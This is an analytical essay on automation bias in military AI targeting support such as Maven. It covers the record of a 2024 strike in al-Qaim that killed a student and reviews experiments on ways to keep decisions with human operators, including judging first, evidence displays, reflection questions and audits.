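States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Dorsey observes that these talks have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons. The negotiators' mandate, which required them to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026, was also limited to these weapons. Their working definition of November 2024 describes a system that can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user". Software that waits for a person to click "approve"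 does not meet that definition.

Broader international commitments are not binding. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general, and the UN then collected views on the subject. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in 2023 and endorsed by more than 50 states, is more relevant because it calls for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias.

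Decision support falls largely outside the rules written for autonomous weapons, often because a person has to give approval. An army could avoid those stricter rules by adding an approval button to a system, even if the operator has twenty seconds and nothing to check. The operator and the people who planned the attack would still have a legal duty to verify the target and take precautions.

### The record of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's death

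Investigators can apply any of these rules to a strike only if they know what each person saw and did. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three of their troops in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a missile hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student who was standing beside it. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), he had just come out of his house after hearing noise overhead.

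Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. She was speaking about the night's strikes in general. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) connects her statement to al-Rawi's death, but the military has never confirmed that software helped find that car.

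The military's admission that it killed him also came in stages. At the end of 2024 it acknowledged that two civilians had died that night, though Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* notes that the military's report did not distinguish between Iraq and a separate incident in Syria. In January 2025 it sent al-Rawi's family a short condolence letter that named him but did not explain how he had died. A Pentagon report that July confirmed the death of one man.

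When reporters asked about AI, Central Command first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". It then said it had no way of knowing whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. Both statements can be true if nobody recorded whether Maven had contributed, but then the lack of any indication is very weak evidence that nobody used AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says they have not examined the technology involved in choosing the target.

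Dorsey told The Independent that the answer implied the military was not keeping records of its targeting assessments. That may go too far, because Central Command also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm, so its investigators presumably had some record of both. The records may lack only a link between the file on the strike and what Maven had displayed.

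Such a link would need to record times as well as names. Suppose Maven marked the car at 21:04 and an officer approved the strike at 21:20. If an analyst had already reported the car at 20:50 from a phone intercept, the mark may have added little. If the mark came first and, according to the log, the analyst opened nothing else before nominating the car, her own evidence is very unlikely to have decided the nomination.

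The record would also have to cover the final seconds before the missile landed. If al-Rawi came out because of the noise, an estimate that nobody was near the car could have been correct when an officer approved it but wrong by impact. In that case, Maven might have found the right car, and the legal question would be whether anyone was still watching the street and could have stopped the attack.

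Even a complete log of one strike could not show how much weight the unit usually gave to Maven. In the SCHUFA case, the Court relied on what lenders did in almost all cases, not only on OQ's application. An investigator would similarly need to know how many of Maven's nominations the unit rejected, and how often it rejected them when there was evidence against them.

The Senate committee's proposal to keep the data and logic behind target selection would preserve the software's part of this record. A U.S. House bill, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, would require procedures to identify each person responsible for authorising or supervising a use of force that involves an AI-enabled system. Records kept under both proposals could show what Maven had marked and who approved the strike, but not whether that person had looked at anything besides the mark.

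## Ways to keep the decision with the operator

A complete record of a strike helps investigators, but it comes too late to protect the people in the building it hit. To keep the decision with the operator before a strike, an organisation has to change what she sees, when she sees it, or how long she has to think about it. Each change counters only some influences. For example, an analyst who writes down her own judgment before seeing the software's has some protection against anchoring, but none against a filter that has removed a lorry from what she sees.

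### Judging before seeing the answer

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to hide the machine's output until the operator has recorded an answer. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 160 trainee teachers in China. They worked through 12 classroom situations, six with correct AI advice and six with misleading advice. In one, a pupil rarely spoke but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement. Half the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before they saw the advice, and the other half saw the advice first.

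People who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a right answer when the advice was misleading, and their odds of copying the bad advice completely were 60 percent lower. Their odds of a right answer were 18 percent lower when the advice was correct. That difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from 40 percent lower to 13 percent higher, so judging first may reduce accuracy when the advice is correct by an amount the experiment was too small to detect.

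Operators who decide before seeing the machine's advice may keep their wrong answers as well as their right ones. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a task closer to intelligence work. People judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from software that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one experiment, the software's answer appeared only if it contradicted the answer the person had just given. People then kept their first answer 84 percent of the time when it was right and 41 percent of the time when it was wrong. Overall performance was not significantly different from when the advice appeared with the photographs. Letting people request advice didn't improve overall performance either. They requested it on about a quarter of the pairs, and followed it more readily than advice they had not asked for.

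People who commit to an answer before seeing a machine's advice resist good advice as well as bad. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that experts in earlier studies used an AI's advice less after making their own judgment, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, add that people still have to work backwards from the output to what might justify it, and are now anchored to their own answer instead of the machine's.

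Asking operators for a provisional decision before they see the software's output need not slow them down. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment on reading medical images, participants who decided first spent no more time on the task. This approach suits nominations better than raw detections, because nobody can look at every frame. Even with nominations, an analyst who sees 50 vehicles chosen by software already knows that it flagged them as suspicious. Her unit could mix in some vehicles that the software had discarded, without telling her which.

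### Evidence for and against

One remedy for a lowered decision threshold is to show the operator evidence instead of a recommendation. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the only AI design that did not significantly lower the threshold worked this way. The display might list three possibilities for the lorry (launcher, fuel carrier and farm vehicle), with the evidence for and against each.

Removing the recommendation may not remove the machine's influence. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, had 402 people judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction with an explanation, and another saw only the model's evidence for and against each category. Both groups were more accurate than people without help. When their first answer differed from the model's, people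 who saw the prediction switched to it 41 percent of the time. Those who saw only the evidence switched to the model's answer 39 percent of the time, although they were never shown it.

The model's own weights determined what the display listed as evidence and which side it supported. If a model had learned to associate launchers with gravel, the display would list gravel as evidence for a launcher. An analyst could notice this and discount it, which she could not do if the display gave only a label. But the display would help her more if some of the evidence came from another source, and if she could add a possibility that the software had not listed.

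### Discarded vehicles and old labels

Someone has to check items the software did not highlight to find what it missed. Suppose the analyst who opens the top 50 of 1,000 vehicles each day finds 30 launchers a day, and a colleague who opens 50 of the other 950 at random each day finds ten launchers in 20 days. The unit can then estimate that it misses about nine or ten launchers a day, although with so few finds, the true number could plausibly be from 5 to 17. Its recall is therefore probably between 63 and 87 percent.

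This doubles the number of vehicles that people open and turns up only one launcher every two days, but it shows how many launchers the unit misses and what kind they are. If most of the ten are a new type under netting, the developers know what to add to the training data. To check for objects missed within a picture, a colleague can search a sample of unmarked frames with the boxes switched off.

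Every label should show its source, its date and, separately, the date of the imagery behind it, so that the analyst can spot stale data. If the box, score, ranking and summary all show the same detection number as their source, she can also see that they are one piece of evidence, not four.

Showing a label's date is easy if the database holds one. But on a target list that a command has compiled over decades, most labels may be old, and officers soon stop reacting to old dates if they see them on every entry. A stricter rule would block a nomination until someone had compared the label with a recent image. At ten minutes each, checking 1,000 fixed targets would take about 167 hours. A command has time for that in the months before a war, but not on its first morning. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether officers act on such dates.

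### Questions from a reflection machine

A reflection machine is software that questions the operator's choice instead of proposing one. In *Reflection Machines*, Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023) suggest basing its questions on the weakest evidence for the operator's choice, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing evidence that could have changed the recommendation.

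One example is a 40-year-old man who had had back pain for more than a year. A decision-support tool put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28 percent, and the surgeon sent him to a pain-management programme, where the pain persisted. A physiotherapist there thought of spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the space around the nerves in the spine. A scan confirmed it, and three months after an operation his symptoms had gone.

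With a reflection machine, the surgeon might have entered the referral to the programme and received a question instead of a recommendation: what explains leg pain that comes on after 500 metres of walking and goes away with rest? He might then have realised that stenosis would explain it and ordered the scan. If an earlier scan had already ruled out stenosis, he could have said so and confirmed the referral.

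The example relies on hindsight. To generate that question, the software would need the walking distance in its data and a way to pick it out from everything else in the file.

Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, describe a working prototype for back pain that they showed to six spine specialists. One of its questions was whether a patient's age was relevant, given that he was 47 and close to a threshold at 50. The specialists generally thought such questions would not help them much, because they already considered these factors or thought them minor. But they thought the questions could be useful as reminders at the end of a long day, and for novices who might otherwise just follow the tool. For example, the tool counted previous operations but not how long ago they happened, and one from 20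 years earlier might hardly matter.

Fischer and colleagues also had a language model write questions. A few were about measurements, such as haemoglobin, that were not in the patient data. An analyst who was asked about a nonexistent radar track could waste an hour looking for it.

The interviews recorded opinions, so they don't show whether the questions improve decisions. Tian and colleagues come closer to testing that. A third group in their house-price experiment used a chat system that looked for weaknesses in each person's own reasoning and never showed the model's prediction. This group's final answers matched the model's in 54 percent of the cases where the model was wrong, compared with 67 percent for people who saw the prediction. But the group also answered wrongly in 28 percent of the cases where the model was right, compared with 20 percent for those who saw the prediction.

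The model was right in 80 percent of cases, so the second difference matters more. In 100 cases, the questioning would keep people from agreeing with two or three of the model's wrong predictions, but would also lead them to disagree with about six of its correct ones. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and people found the questioning more mentally demanding. It reduced agreement with wrong predictions only among people who knew something about the housing market, which is mildly encouraging for trained analysts, who know their subject.

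### Reasons to doubt an output

A defeater is information that gives the operator a reason to doubt a particular output. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish undercutting defeaters, which cast doubt on the data behind an output, from rebutting defeaters, which support a different answer. In their medical example, a system recommends one diagnosis, and the rebutting defeater is a display of laboratory values that fit another.

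Suppose software labels a lorry as a launcher and the analyst moves to confirm the label. She sees a note that the image is nine days old, an undercutting defeater, and beside it yesterday's photograph of the same lorry loaded with hay, a rebutting defeater. She knows that some crews use hay as a disguise, so she asks for a thermal image before deciding. For the school in Minab, the age of the label could have been an undercutting defeater, and the school's own website a rebutting one.

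Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias, but they report no test of them. Palantir's newer features for flagging inconsistent intelligence seem to be the closest equivalent in use. With too many defeaters, the analyst would either do all the work the software was supposed to save her or learn to ignore them.

### A small audit

An organisation can find out which remedy it needs by measuring how the software affects its own staff. One method is to have staff judge the same cases with and without the software's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with pathologists and found an average weight of advice of 0.51, meaning that they moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's.

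Suppose a unit has images of 200 lorries that it later identified. The software was right about 160 of them, left 20 launchers unmarked and marked 20 farm lorries as launchers. Two groups of analysts who have never seen the images divide the 200 among themselves, and only one group sees the software's output.

| Lorries | Right without the output | Right with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output correct (160) | 128 (80%) | 148 (93%) |
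| Farm lorry marked as a launcher (20) | 15 (75%) | 13 (65%) |
| Launcher left unmarked (20) | 15 (75%) | 5 (25%) |
| All (200) | 158 (79%) | 166 (83%) |

The software raises overall accuracy, but analysts who see its output overlook 15 of the 20 unmarked launchers, while those without it overlook five. An evaluator who looked only at the bottom row would miss this. The difference for falsely marked farm lorries is small enough to be chance. This unit needs people to search unmarked frames much more than it needs warnings about false marks.

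The software raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 30 when it is wrong, so using it reduces overall accuracy once more than about 29 percent of its outputs are wrong. In this archive 20 percent were wrong, and a new kind of camouflage could raise that share.

The unit can log what each analyst opens to distinguish those who didn't look from those who looked but deferred to the machine's output. If analysts with the output overlooked 15 launchers and never opened the second image for 12 of them, they missed most of the launchers because they stopped searching. The unit should also repeat the test every few months. If analysts without the output mistake more farm lorries for launchers than they did before, their own standard has shifted.

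If an archive contains too few errors, testers can insert some, as Dratsch and colleagues did in the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Airport security services do this during live work by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. A targeting unit would need a lock that made it impossible to strike a planted nomination. It should also plant few of them, because analysts who saw frequent errors would learn to distrust the system more than its real record warrants. If one nomination in 100 were planted, a unit with 1,000 nominations a day would still get ten tests daily.

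Finally, the unit can log how often operators disagree with the software and why. It should ask operators for a short reason whether they approve or reject, because asking only about rejections would make approval easier. Developers could learn something useful from fifty rejections that mention hay, while fifty that say "don't trust it" would suggest a different problem.

Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, warns that such measurement is hard. Analysts rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently, and military units have few people to spare for controlled trials. An archive of solved cases will contain too many easy ones, because hard cases often stay unsolved. Dstl therefore recommends testing with real users on real problems as well, and letting analysts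 help choose the measures.

Dstl advises telling analysts who are surveyed about their workload that nobody is reviewing their performance. The same assurance would make sense in an audit, because people who feel watched may check more than usual. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Skitka showing that people make fewer automation errors when they are accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. So an audit could report results only for the group, while supervisors hold individuals accountable for their everyday work.

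### Marking what the machine wrote

In a research note in the CIA's journal, Debora Pfaff warns that generative AI affects how analysts frame a problem, and proposes changes to how they work. Analysts would have to mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used. Agencies would keep requiring dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis. They would also use several models along with human judgement, teach analysts how the models fail, keep audit logs, and review cases where AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

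The prompt may be the most useful of these disclosures. A reader who learns that the analyst asked, "Which military vehicles could this be?" can see why nobody considered a farmer. Marking the text alone would reveal less, and it would not restore a caveat that the model had dropped. Linking each sentence to the original report would better help readers find the missing caveat, if they had time to follow the links. Pfaff offers no evidence on how well any of her proposals work.

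Dstl starts earlier, with the data, and tells analysts to ask where a dataset came from, why someone produced it and whether anyone had an incentive to distort it. Crime figures, for instance, depend on what police officers choose to record, and an officer who prevents a crime by talking to someone may leave no data. A list of suspected militants could likewise reflect where an army had been listening. Dstl also recommends mapping how old and new systems connect and which parts are hidden. In Minab, such a map might have shown that the tool holding the 2019 correction did not feed the target database.

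The guide recommends healthy scepticism about the evidence, but warns that constant talk of bias can make analysts doubt themselves too much and undermine the experience they need when events move fast.

### The price of slowing down

Nearly all these remedies add time and effort, and de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that workplaces adopt AI to decide faster and with less effort. Dstl says AI can cut decision times from weeks to minutes, but accepts that people will spend some of the saved time working out why the system gave its answer, and says they may decide better as a result.

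Whether a question is worth asking depends on what else reviewers could do in the time it takes. The 20 reviewers have 200 hours a day for 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. A question that takes one minute per nomination uses almost 17 hours. In that time, reviewers could properly verify 33 nominations at half an hour each and catch about three errors. The question is therefore a better use of time only if it exposes at least four errors in the 1,000 nominations without causing reviewers to reject many correct ones.

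A reflection prompt will probably fail if reviewers learn to click through it. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that reflection can become routine, and suggest varied follow-up questions that demand an answer specific to the case. Those take longer than a minute. Asking less often may save time, for instance only when someone approves a nomination without opening an image, or when two sources disagree. De Jong adds that experienced professionals may think such prompts imply they are incompetent. Asking everyone under the same conditions would at least avoid singling people out.

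Rejection of correct outputs is harder to prevent, because a question that makes an officer doubt a wrong label can also make her doubt a right one. The harm depends on which output she doubts. Hesitating over the nomination of a building that will still be there tomorrow delays the strike, but hesitating over a warning that children are inside may lead to their deaths. An organisation could therefore ask the questions before approvals to attack and let warnings through without them.

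Missile defence doesn't fit that rule, because the people the battery is protecting can die if approval comes late. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines are of little use when someone has only seconds to decide. A Patriot crew facing an incoming missile has no time to answer a reflection machine's questions, but the officer who decides that morning whether to switch the battery to automatic fire usually does.
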